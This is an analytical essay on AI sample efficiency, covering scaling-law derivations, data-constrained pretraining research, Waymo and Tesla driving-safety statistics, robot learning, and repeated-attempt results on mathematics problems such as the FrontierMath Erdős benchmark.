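The human brain has roughly 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Patel assumes that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters (weights). If a synapse does about as much as a parameter, which is very uncertain, the brain is 20 to 30 times larger. Larger networks learn more from each token, so the brain's size might explain why people need so little text.

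Researchers can estimate how far this explanation goes with a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs. The best known comes from DeepMind's 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) attributes E to the part of language that nobody could predict, A/N^α to having too small a model, and B/D^β to having too little data.

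Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. With a fixed amount of computing power, a developer who makes the model 1% larger must therefore train it on about 1% less text. The model is compute-optimal when such a trade no longer reduces the loss, which happens when

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The loss due to size is then β/α times the loss due to data, and the two together equal (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. With infinitely many parameters, the loss due to size disappears. A smaller dataset D′ can then give the same total loss, provided that

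B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

and therefore

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This ratio is the largest factor by which increasing model size alone could reduce the data needed. It depends only on the two exponents, which differ somewhat between studies. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the original Chinchilla fit in 2024, and *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fits the same formula to a newer set of models.

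| Fit | α | β | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chinchilla | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Corrected Chinchilla | 0.35 | 0.37 | 7 times |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.435 | 8.5 times |

Within the uncertainty ranges that Qin and colleagues report, the maximum saving in data is a factor of between about 6 and 13. A network 20 times larger, roughly the size Patel assumes for the brain, would need about a quarter of the data. Patel, who rounds the limit to 10, concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

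The calculation applies to compute-optimal models, which have about 20 training tokens per parameter. Developers often train much smaller models on up to 2,000 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run. Such a model is limited mainly by its size, and the same formula implies that a model with infinitely many parameters could match it with 160 to 200 times less data. Much of that saving would come from reversing the developers' choice to use extra data. Even with the full saving, a 100,000-fold gap would be at least 500-fold.

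The law also describes models that read each piece of text once. As Lovelace and colleagues point out, large models that read the same text repeatedly begin to memorise it, and their predictions on new text can get worse. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a shortage of data raised the loss more for large models than for small ones, whereas the formula predicts the same increase for both. When text is scarce, extra parameters may therefore save even less data than the formula predicts.

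More importantly, researchers fit the constants to one family of training methods. A better method could have different exponents or a much smaller B. The derivation therefore gives good reason to think that enlarging current models won't make them as sample-efficient as people, but it places no limit on what a different way of training could achieve. One speculative proposal, from Gwern, is to train extremely large networks on small, varied datasets, with unusually large weight changes at each step and strong measures against memorisation. He suspects that such a network would perform poorly for most of its training and then begin to generalise as people do.

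### Getting more from the same text

Companies used to have little reason to use text efficiently, because more was always available. That is changing because the computing power developers use for pre-training grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3%. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how well a model could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. They used 200 million tokens, which happens to match Patel's estimate for a person.

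The experiments began with the standard approach of training on the same text several times and making the model larger. Both changes improved predictions at first and then made them worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Much stronger weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero during training and so discourages memorisation, fixed this. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With weight decay adjusted, larger models always did better, although the gains shrank. The fitted curve puts the 1.4-billion-parameter model within 0.04 of the lowest loss that a model of any size could reach on this text.

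Kim and colleagues then tried ensembling, which means training several models and averaging their predictions. Each model was trained on the same text, but in a different order and from different starting weights. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the limit for a single model of any size. One explanation is that a text has many features that help with prediction, and a single network tends to rely on only some of them, while separately trained networks pick up different ones.

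Kim and colleagues estimate that their method, with both larger models and more of them, needs 5.17 times less data than the standard approach. They extrapolated that figure to infinite computing power. In a more practical test, they continued training an existing model on mathematical text. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens, repeated several times, beat a model trained on all 73 billion in the ordinary way, which they count as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency.

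These ensembles look like an unusual case of the scale claim. Several copies learned more than one copy could, but they didn't pool experience, because they all read the same text. The gain came from differences between the copies, as in Henrich's model of human culture. An ensemble can also be used to improve a single model, which removes the need to run many copies afterwards. Kim and colleagues trained one small model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the improvement.

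Work in 2026 has added to these gains and shown where they run out:

- Xu and colleagues hid random words in the training text and had the model predict the next word from both the complete and the damaged version. This was worth about 1.3 times as much unique text, on top of strong weight decay.
- *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) combined ensembling with artificial text, some of it rephrased from the originals. The loss fell at least 0.12 below the limit for ensembles trained only on real text.
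- Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, worked out how to adjust the training settings as models grow. With 100 million tokens, their method reduced the loss by more than 0.15 compared with earlier recipes, which makes a model's uncertainty about the next token about 14% smaller.
- *q0* (2026) aims to make ensembles cheaper by saving several versions of a model from one training run instead of training each separately.

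According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training a model on the same text up to four times was almost as good as using fresh text, but that the benefit then faded quickly. Qin and colleagues expect even this rule to hold only for medium-sized models of around 3 billion parameters, because larger models get less from repeated or paraphrased text. They are extrapolating from models of at most 600 million parameters, but their work suggests that the largest models may benefit least from repetition, the simplest remedy for a shortage of text. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay reduced the damage from repetition by about 70%.

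Even combined, these savings would leave most of the gap. Multiplying an 8.5-fold saving from unlimited size by 5.17 and 1.3 gives a total saving of less than 60-fold, and probably counts part of the benefit twice. If the gap is 100,000-fold, a factor of more than 1,000 would remain. But all of these experiments are recent and small, and researchers have only begun to work on the problem seriously.

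### Is the brain's learning algorithm much better?

Some argue that most of the gap comes from unfairly comparing experienced people with untrained networks. A child learns what a dog is by seeing and touching dogs and then attaches a word to it, while a text-only model has to work out the meaning from other words. The brain is also larger than current models, and developers have mostly tried to reduce cost rather than the amount of data needed. On this view, familiar methods can close the rest of the gap. These include larger models, artificial data and practice inside a learned model of the world, as in the Atari programs. Most of these methods use more computing power for each real example. Training an ensemble of eight models, for instance, takes eight times as much computing power as training one.

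This argument is persuasive for individual tasks but less so for the total amount of language. The evidence from blind people weakens the claim that sensory data explains the gap, and the scaling law limits how much of the gap size can explain. Familiar methods may close the rest, but nobody has yet trained a generally capable model on as few words as a child encounters.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the brain uses a far better learning algorithm than current AI does, and that nobody has discovered it yet. He regards the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, as a fairly uniform learning system whose design is simple enough to fit in the genome. Like Yudkowsky, he points out that little evolution separates this design from a chimpanzee's. In his example, developers who wanted current AI to run a restaurant would gather emails and records from many successful owners or build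 a restaurant simulator, though no human owner has needed to do either.

Byrnes thinks a better algorithm would save computing power as well as data. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of the time could run an AI as capable and fast as a person. He has since guessed that one gaming graphics card might be enough to train such an AI from scratch. He bases this mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain does, and only partly on how little data the brain needs to learn.

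Gwern gives several reasons to doubt that such an algorithm exists. Researchers have proposed many learning rules that real neurons could follow, and none works better in artificial networks than backpropagation, the standard method of tracing errors back through a network. Human brains look much like enlarged primate brains, without any obvious new mechanism. Different network designs tend to improve at similar rates as they grow, which suggests a network's design matters less than its size. The last point is ambiguous, because all the designs might share the same weakness.

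This disagreement may depend most on how much computing the brain does. One rough estimate puts a human lifetime at 3 × 10²³ operations, which would have cost about $200,000 to buy in 2025. At six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 5 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens would take 3 × 10²⁷ operations, or 10,000 times as many, if every parameter were used for every token. If the estimate for the brain is even roughly right, people learn with less data and less computing than frontier models do, and human-level sample efficiency need not take a lot of computing. If the brain actually does thousands of times more computation than estimated, as some studies of single neurons might suggest, its efficiency could come from doing more computation on each example.

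If better sample efficiency mainly takes more computing power, companies with large data centres can build better learners gradually, much as they add more copies. If it depends on an undiscovered algorithm, individual capability could improve suddenly, and existing hardware could run a very large number of the improved systems.

### When wasteful training pays

Supporters of the scale claim can accept the whole gap and still argue that it doesn't matter much. Patel imagines a person with a learning disability who has to read every public repository on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay for that training, because the person would be old by the end of it and could then work on only one project at a time. An AI developer can spread the same cost over every copy of a model.

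The reasoning fits in a short formula. Suppose that giving a model a skill costs F, including data and training, that each use of the skill then costs r to run, and that a person would charge w for the same work. Training the model is cheaper when the number of uses n satisfies

n > F / (w − r)

If a skill costs $10 million to train, and each use costs $1 to run where a person would charge $50, the training pays for itself after about 204,000 uses. For a task that people do a million times a year, that takes less than eleven weeks. Making the model more sample-efficient would lower the training cost, but the company would profit anyway. A model could therefore remain a hundred times less sample-efficient than people and still take over a large share of common office work.

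For a task that comes up 500 times a year, the same model would need about 400 years to pay for itself. A learner that needed a hundredth of the data and cost a hundredth as much to train would need about four years. Much specialised work comes up this rarely, such as following one company's procedures or maintaining an unusual machine. Patel says software engineering is one of the jobs where unfamiliar problems keep coming up, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

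The formula also assumes that a company can buy the data before it needs the skill. When a tax law changes, there may be no worked examples for months, and by the time there are enough, the rules may have changed again. Some problems have no earlier examples at all. A team designing the first treatment for a new disease may have only a handful of experimental results, each taking weeks to obtain. Billions of later uses could pay for almost any amount of training, but the team would still have only those results to learn from.

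## Self-driving cars: learning from a fleet

People make billions of car trips a year, so a developer can spread the cost of training a self-driving system over many of them. But practice is much harder to get than in Go or Dota 2. A car can't gather road experience faster than real time, every mile costs money, and a mistake can kill someone.

Most of the evidence comes from two American companies, Waymo and Tesla. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Tesla sells a system called FSD (Supervised), which steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Tesla also runs a much smaller driverless taxi service.

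### How a fleet learns

Companies differ in the details, but fleet learning broadly works like this:

1. Every car drives with the same trained network and records what its sensors detect and how the car moves.
2. Software picks out rare or informative events, such as a near miss, an unusual object or a moment when a human driver took over. Most miles are uneventful and add little.
3. Engineers add these events to the training data and train a new version of the network in a data centre.
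4. They test the new version in a simulator, on recorded events and on variations of them. In one variation, a pedestrian might step into the road half a second earlier.
5. If the new version passes, the company sends it to every car.

The cars pool recordings for one central training run, whereas Hinton's parallel copies merge their weight changes. A car that handles a junction badly in the morning will handle it just as badly in the afternoon, but the whole fleet may do better after the next update.

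Pooling experience matters because dangerous events are rare. By Waymo's figures, human drivers in its cities have a crash with a serious injury about once every 4.8 million miles. That is more than five lifetimes of driving, so most people never experience one. Waymo's fleet drives that far in about nine days.

Simulation partly removes the real-time limit. Waymo trains its driving software on billions of simulated miles. Its simulator, derived from Google's Genie 3, generates artificial camera and laser-sensor data. Tesla trains inside a similar model built from its fleet's video. As with Dreamer's imagined play, simulated miles are only as realistic as the model that generates them.

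### Lifetimes of driving

Waymo puts its mileage in human terms by assuming that a person drives 850,000 miles in a lifetime, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Patel puts a learner's practice at about 20 hours, which is 500 miles at 25 miles an hour. Tesla's supervised mileage comes from its own online counter, as reported in Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग*, and its driverless mileage comes from TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026).

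| Driver | Miles | Lifetimes of driving |
|---|---|---|
| Learner after 20 hours | About 500 | 0.0006 |
| Average person, whole life | 850,000 | 1 |
| Waymo, driverless, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 319 |
| Tesla, driverless, January to October 2026 | 3.1 million | 3.6 |
| Tesla, supervised, to November 2026 | 18.0 billion | 21,200 |
| City streets only, within Tesla's supervised total | 7.17 billion | 8,400 |

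Tesla's customers added the latest billion miles in a little over three weeks, or about 50 lifetimes a day.

Waymo's total is about 540,000 times the learner's 500 miles, but that ratio exaggerates the difference in sample efficiency, because a learner who has just passed the test is still a poor driver. Self-driving cars are usually judged against experienced adults, who have driven tens or hundreds of thousands of miles.

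The totals also don't measure how much training the systems needed. Waymo drove most of its miles to run a business, after its cars were already good enough to carry passengers without a driver. But its total leaves out simulated miles and test drives with a person at the wheel.

### Waymo's crash record

Over its 271.3 million miles, Waymo reports far fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It counts every crash that one of its cars was in, whoever was at fault:

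| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
| Pedestrian injured | 93% | 87 |
| Cyclist injured | 86% | 56 |
| Motorcyclist injured | 82% | 36 |

The human baseline comes from police crash records and mileage data for the same areas, excluding motorways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure, because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, rather than 82%. Waymo's researchers published these methods in a peer-reviewed journal, along with a comparison at 7.1 million miles. The newer figures apply the same methods to later data.

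The comparison has limits. Waymo can't compare its cars with human drivers at the same time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night, and its cities have no significant snow. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the company hasn't yet driven far enough to measure fatal crashes separately. The serious-injury result depends on very few crashes, since the percentages imply that Waymo had about three where human drivers would have had 58.

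The baseline also includes drunk, tired and distracted people, many of them in old cars. Critics cited by Infobae argue that the comparison mostly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. That seems too dismissive, since the cars also plan their route through traffic and handle junctions on their own. Still, Waymo's figures show only that its cars are safer than average human driving, not that they are safer than an alert, skilled person in a new car, which would be closer to superhuman performance.

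An independent check supports the main result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body of US car insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates behind the 68% figure as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Companies had to report even scrapes that most drivers would ignore, so the researchers had to judge which of Waymo's crashes were serious enough to count. They included 64 in the 68% comparison.

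Waymo was therefore already safer than average after about 59 lifetimes of driverless experience. Much more driving since then has changed the comparison little. Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes was 79% at 96 million miles, according to Understanding AI, and 82% at both 221 million and 271 million miles.

One likely reason is that other drivers cause many of the remaining crashes. Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's 45 most serious crashes over several months and found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was a mechanical failure in which a wheel came off. About half of Waymo's injury crashes involve one vehicle running into the back of another. Waymo has cut these crashes by only 48%, compared with 96% for crashes between vehicles at junctions. However much a car has learned, it can do little to stop another driver from hitting it from behind. The figures are also cumulative, so any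 recent improvement would show up slowly.

### Tesla's supervised and driverless cars

Tesla's supervised record is much larger but is weaker evidence of what the machine can do. Over twelve months, its customers drove 9.48 billion miles in North America with the system on and had 1,579 major collisions, mostly crashes in which an airbag deployed. According to Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*, that is one every 6.0 million miles, compared with one every 2.0 million in Teslas that people drove themselves with modern safety features. Tesla puts the US average at one every 660,000 miles.

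Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet the "most direct and statistically valid" one, and it does avoid comparing new cars with old ones. But *New Tesla FSD safety data*, by the safety engineer Koopman (2025), raised several objections to an earlier edition of the report that apply here too. Owners are more likely to use the system on easy roads and in good weather. Tesla attributes a crash to the system only if it was active in the last five seconds before the crash, while federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. Most importantly, a supervising person can prevent many of the machine's mistakes from becoming crashes, so the record measures the person and the machine together.

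Tesla's driverless service provides a little direct evidence. By 18 October, its cars had driven 3.1 million miles without an injury. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over those miles. If that estimate is right, luck probably doesn't explain the result, and the cars' true injury rate is probably less than a third of the human rate. However, both the estimate and the crash count come from Tesla.

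Earlier data look worse. Electrek reports that Tesla's Austin taxis had 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles up to February 2026, about four times the human rate in similar conditions. Tesla counts driverless miles only from 22 January, so people were probably monitoring the cars for much of that distance. The 14 crashes may include minor ones that a human driver wouldn't report. The two results cover different periods and kinds of crash, so both could be correct.

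In December Tesla announced that its taxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company didn't make clear whether the total includes supervised driving.

Tesla's customers have driven 66 times as far using its driving system as Waymo's cars have driven without a human driver, yet Waymo has run a large driverless service for years. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, first suggested that 6 billion miles would be enough for unsupervised driving, then raised the figure to 10 billion. Tesla's fleet has now driven more than 18 billion miles, and customers still have to watch the road. This is evidence against a simple version of the scale claim, in which the system with the most experience performs best.

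Waymo and Tesla differ in much more than mileage. Waymo's cars have more expensive sensors, including lasers that measure distance, and drive in areas the company has mapped in detail. Tesla relies mainly on cameras and wants its system to work almost everywhere. Making each car more capable and the task narrower seems to have helped Waymo more than billions of extra miles have helped Tesla.

### Why do cars need so much more practice than people?

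Byrnes, who thinks the brain uses a far better learning algorithm, accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of practice with a fleet's total, because the teenager also has years of life experience. But he says that no existing general-purpose algorithm would drive as well as a person even if it were given the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, followed by 30 hours in a real car. If one could, he argues, companies would have taken that approach, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

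This is a good argument that something is missing from current methods, but it doesn't show how much is missing. In the essay Byrnes was answering, the author proposes a less exotic solution, a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, and gives a 60% chance that such a system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. It would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current car computer. Two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours, nearly 900 times a learner's 20 hours but a tiny fraction of what either fleet has recorded.

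Life experience accounts for a large part of the apparent gap. A sixteen-year-old has been awake for roughly 85,000 hours and has learned to see, judge distances and predict what other people will do. At 25 miles an hour, Waymo's driverless total comes to about 11 million hours, or 130 times the teenager's waking hours. Tesla's supervised total, at an assumed 40 miles an hour, is about 5,300 times the teenager's. Tesla's ratio is within the range of 1,000 to 10,000 that Patel gives for driving, but Waymo's is well below it.

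These ratios are very rough because they count an hour in a classroom the same as an hour on the road. Most of childhood is less useful for learning to drive than driving itself, which would make the teenager look more efficient than the ratios suggest. Counting Waymo's simulated miles would widen the gap further.

The size of the network in the car may also matter. According to the same essay, Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory. At half a byte per parameter, it could hold at most 32 billion parameters, even if nothing else used the memory. The human brain has at least 3,000 times as many synapses. If driving follows a scaling law like the one for language models, a network this small needs far more data and may never drive well enough, so Tesla may need better hardware as well as more miles.

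Limited memory convincingly explains why there would be a limit on how well the finished car can drive, but it explains less convincingly how many miles the developer needs. A company can train a very large network in a data centre and then train a small one to imitate it, as Kim and colleagues did when one small language model kept most of the benefit of eight. The large network could learn efficiently from few miles even if it never fitted in a car. People also use their synapses for everything else they do, and nobody knows what share driving requires.

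A direct test would give a large network broad experience of the world and then measure how much its driving improved with each extra hour of practice. Neither Byrnes nor the essay cites such a test, so the evidence can't distinguish the effect of a worse algorithm from that of a smaller network or less prior experience of the world.

### Do the skills carry over to new cities?

If the cars had mainly memorised their first cities, they should have crashed much more often in later ones. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and began limited service in Austin in 2024. Atlanta is a later addition. Waymo's injury figures to June 2026 show no such increase:

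| City | Driverless miles | Injury crashes per million miles | Reduction from human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 87% |

The rates in Austin and Atlanta are within or below the range of the older cities, but they correspond to only about 11 injury crashes in Austin and 7 in Atlanta. The IIHS result for Austin was less favourable, with 4% more police-reportable crashes than human drivers, but it came from a small sample in the first months of service.

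Waymo now operates in 15 US cities, according to Clubic. It took about four years to reach its first four cities, so expansion has become much faster. Money and permits are part of the reason, but expanding at this rate would be hard if the cars had to learn each city from scratch.

These places are still fairly similar. The vehicles in Waymo's data travel only on city roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). A person who learned to drive in Phoenix can drive on an unmapped country road the next day and, with care, in snow for the first time that winter. Tesla's supervised system covers a much wider range of roads, in 17 markets from Mexico to South Korea, but with a driver ready to correct it. Neither company has shown that a car can drive safely almost anywhere without help, as people can.

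### Robots and remote control

Robot arms and humanoid robots pose a harder version of the same problem. Patel observes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, mostly of people controlling robots to do tasks, yet he says robots trained on them still can't perform complex, open-ended work. He cites no test results for this.

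A human operator uses the same motors and joints as the robot's own software, so if a person can do the task through the robot, its body can't be the main obstacle. Operators start with a lifetime of handling objects and have to learn only the controls, which explains some of their speed. But millions of hours of experience is more than ten times as long as a 30-year-old has been awake, so the amount of experience alone doesn't explain why people do better.

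Robots also lack the cheap data that cars have. Tesla gets data from customers who pay for their cars and would drive them anyway, while each hour of robot demonstration usually takes an hour of paid work. Large numbers of useful robots would generate their own data, but robots first have to become good enough for people to buy them.

Ordinary video might reduce the need for demonstrations. Dreamer 4, a 2025 successor to the Dreamer programs, learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the game during training. In another test, only 100 of those hours included the players' keyboard and mouse actions, but the model still learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of an action. A robot could perhaps learn from video how objects move, then learn how to move them from a smaller set of demonstrations. Handling real objects also depends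 on forces that video doesn't record, such as how tightly a hand grips a glass.

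## Open mathematics problems: more attempts or a better model

Researchers can give a weaker model many attempts at a mathematics problem and a stronger model only a few, and compare how much they solve. This is practical because each attempt uses only computing power, and a computer can check the result if it is a formal proof. A robot learning to grip a glass, by contrast, has to practise in real time with a real glass, which it may break.

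### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the probability that k of them all fail is (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt (p) | Chance after 1,000 attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 7 |
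| 0.1% | 63% | 693 |
| One in a million | 0.1% | 693,000 |

When p × k is well below 1, the chance of success is roughly p × k. Making ten times as many attempts then helps as much as using a model that is ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt, just as copies and sample efficiency were interchangeable in the earlier model of a fleet. Extra attempts add little when p is high and don't help at all when p is zero.

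The formula usually overestimates real models' chance of success, because copies of one network tend to make similar guesses and so don't fail independently. If one copy fails because it lacks a key idea, the others will probably fail too. Nobody knows p in advance for an unsolved problem, and a long run of failures is evidence that p is tiny or zero.

A success is also useless unless someone can find it among the failures, and this takes a more reliable checker when successes are rarer. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt and makes a million attempts. It would produce one correct answer on average, but a checker that wrongly accepts one bad answer in 10,000 would also pass about 100 wrong ones.

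Mathematics has an unusually good verifier in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks every step and accepts or rejects the whole proof. This removes the need to trust the model (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question and judge whether the answer matters.

### Weak models with thousands of attempts

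In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tested how many more mathematics and programming problems models much weaker than today's could solve with repeated attempts. They allowed up to 10,000 attempts per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved.

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, one open model fixed 15.9% with one attempt per fault and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Five attempts per fault by the open model fixed 29.6% for a total of about $11, while one attempt per fault by Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. But on competitive programming problems, the larger of two Llama models almost always solved more than the smaller one with the same amount of computing.

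These results also show that the formula can greatly overestimate the benefit of more attempts. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of the competitive programming problems with one attempt. If it had the same chance on every problem, it would have solved 86% of them with 10,000 attempts each, but it solved only 7.1%. The model could probably solve a few of the problems given enough attempts, but had little or no chance on most. Models from Pythia, another family of small models, solved none of the problems in 10,000 attempts.

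Without an automatic checker, most of the benefit of extra attempts disappeared. On a set of mathematics word problems, raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 increased one Llama model's coverage, the share of problems it solved at least once, from 82.9% to 98.4%. Brown and colleagues then picked one answer per problem, either by taking the most common answer or by using a second model to score the answers. At best, the extra attempts raised the share of problems answered correctly from 40.5% to 41.4%, because these methods often failed to select the right answer even when the model had produced it.

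### Does reinforcement learning add ability or save attempts?

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own successful attempts, also depends on repeated attempts. It could teach a model to solve new problems, or it could only make the model more reliable on problems it already solves occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them, in one case by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. To check whether lucky guesses explained this, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. In one set, the original model answered 25 such questions correctly and reasoned correctly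 at least once on 24 of them. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly made existing solutions easier to find, whereas training a model on a stronger model's reasoning did add ability.

More recent work supports much of this, at least for small models. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a model with 4 billion parameters on 120 problems from AIME, an American competition for school students:

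| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

With one attempt, the trained model did as well as the untrained model did with almost four, but this advantage had disappeared by 256 attempts. The trained model began its answers with "Alright", and forcing the untrained model to begin the same way produced about a third of the single-attempt improvement.

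Training also made the attempts more alike. Sixteen answers to a problem had 15.6 different openings on average before training and 3.2 afterwards. Zhang and colleagues built a hybrid in which the untrained model wrote most of the text and the trained model replaced about 4% of the tokens, at points where the two models disagreed. The hybrid was nearly as accurate as the trained model with one attempt and reached 67.5% with 256 attempts. This suggests that keeping the attempts varied may matter, as it did for the ensembles of language models. However, Zhang and colleagues say they haven't shown that the loss of variety caused the trained model's lower coverage. The hybrid also uses more computing power per attempt, because it runs both models for every token.

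Reinforcement learning can add ability under narrower conditions. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found gains that persisted even when models had 128 attempts at each problem, provided that pre-training had covered the task only lightly and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Difficulty matters because the model needs successes to learn from. If it makes 1,000 attempts at each practice problem and its chance of success on each attempt is one in a million, only about one problem in a thousand will produce a success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard training therefore stalls on the problems that most require new reasoning, and proposes a curriculum to make them learnable.

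When some attempts do succeed, reinforcement learning turns them into a higher p for every later copy of the model.

### Sixty-eight problems at $300 each

Unsolved problems are a harder test than school competition problems, which have known answers, but most reports about them come from people announcing successes. When OpenAI presented ten mathematical results by its model Astra in August 2026, the company acknowledged that Astra had failed on other major problems but didn't disclose how many, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. The Erdős problems, hundreds of questions posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, range from ones that have shaped whole fields to ones that had attracted almost no attention. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026) reported that a database that included failures put AI's success rate on these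 problems at 1–2% in January 2026, with the successes mostly on the easier ones.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) fixed the problems and the budget in advance, so failures count too. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős problems, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026. He looked for problems that would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. The research group Epoch AI then gave each of five models one attempt at every problem. The model had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean within 72 hours and a $300 budget. It had no internet access, but it could consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

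A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. This favours the individual-capability claim, because every model had the same $300 budget and only the newest one succeeded. Sol could produce roughly twice as much text as Astra within that budget, because Astra costs about twice as much per token.

Two successes are too few on their own to show that Astra is better than any particular rival, because a model with a true success rate of 2 in 68 would still solve none of the problems about 13% of the time. Repeated runs show that Astra's success wasn't luck, at least on these two problems. Epoch AI had Astra attempt them eight more times, and it solved them every time, always for less than $300. The other four models had made eight attempts at these problems between them and failed every time.

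If Sol, the weaker model, had a 1% chance of solving one of these problems on each attempt, it would need 69 attempts for an even chance of solving it, which would cost up to about $20,700. Astra's solutions to problem 74 cost $159 on average. Sol's real chance per attempt could be higher or much lower, since a single failure is almost no evidence of what it is.

There is some evidence that the older models can do more than their scores suggest. One of the ten results OpenAI announced in August was a proof that nonsofic groups exist, which had been an open question in algebra. thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that Sol and Fable have since proved it too, in their ordinary chat interfaces, once people pointed them at the problem. However, knowing that a problem has a solution within reach helps considerably, and the models in Epoch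 AI's test had no such assurance.

Requiring proofs in Lean may also hide some mathematical ability. When an OpenAI model settled the unit distance conjecture, another well-known Erdős problem, its proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). The proof relied on a deep theorem that wasn't in Lean's library, so the formal version had to include a proof of that theorem too. A model could find a correct argument for one of the 68 problems and still run out of money before formalising it.

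### What further attempts added

Epoch AI also ran Astra on the problems again, less systematically, with larger budgets and various changes to the software around the model. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five of the 68:

| Problem | Subject | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
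| 74 | Infinite networks that are almost two-colourable | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
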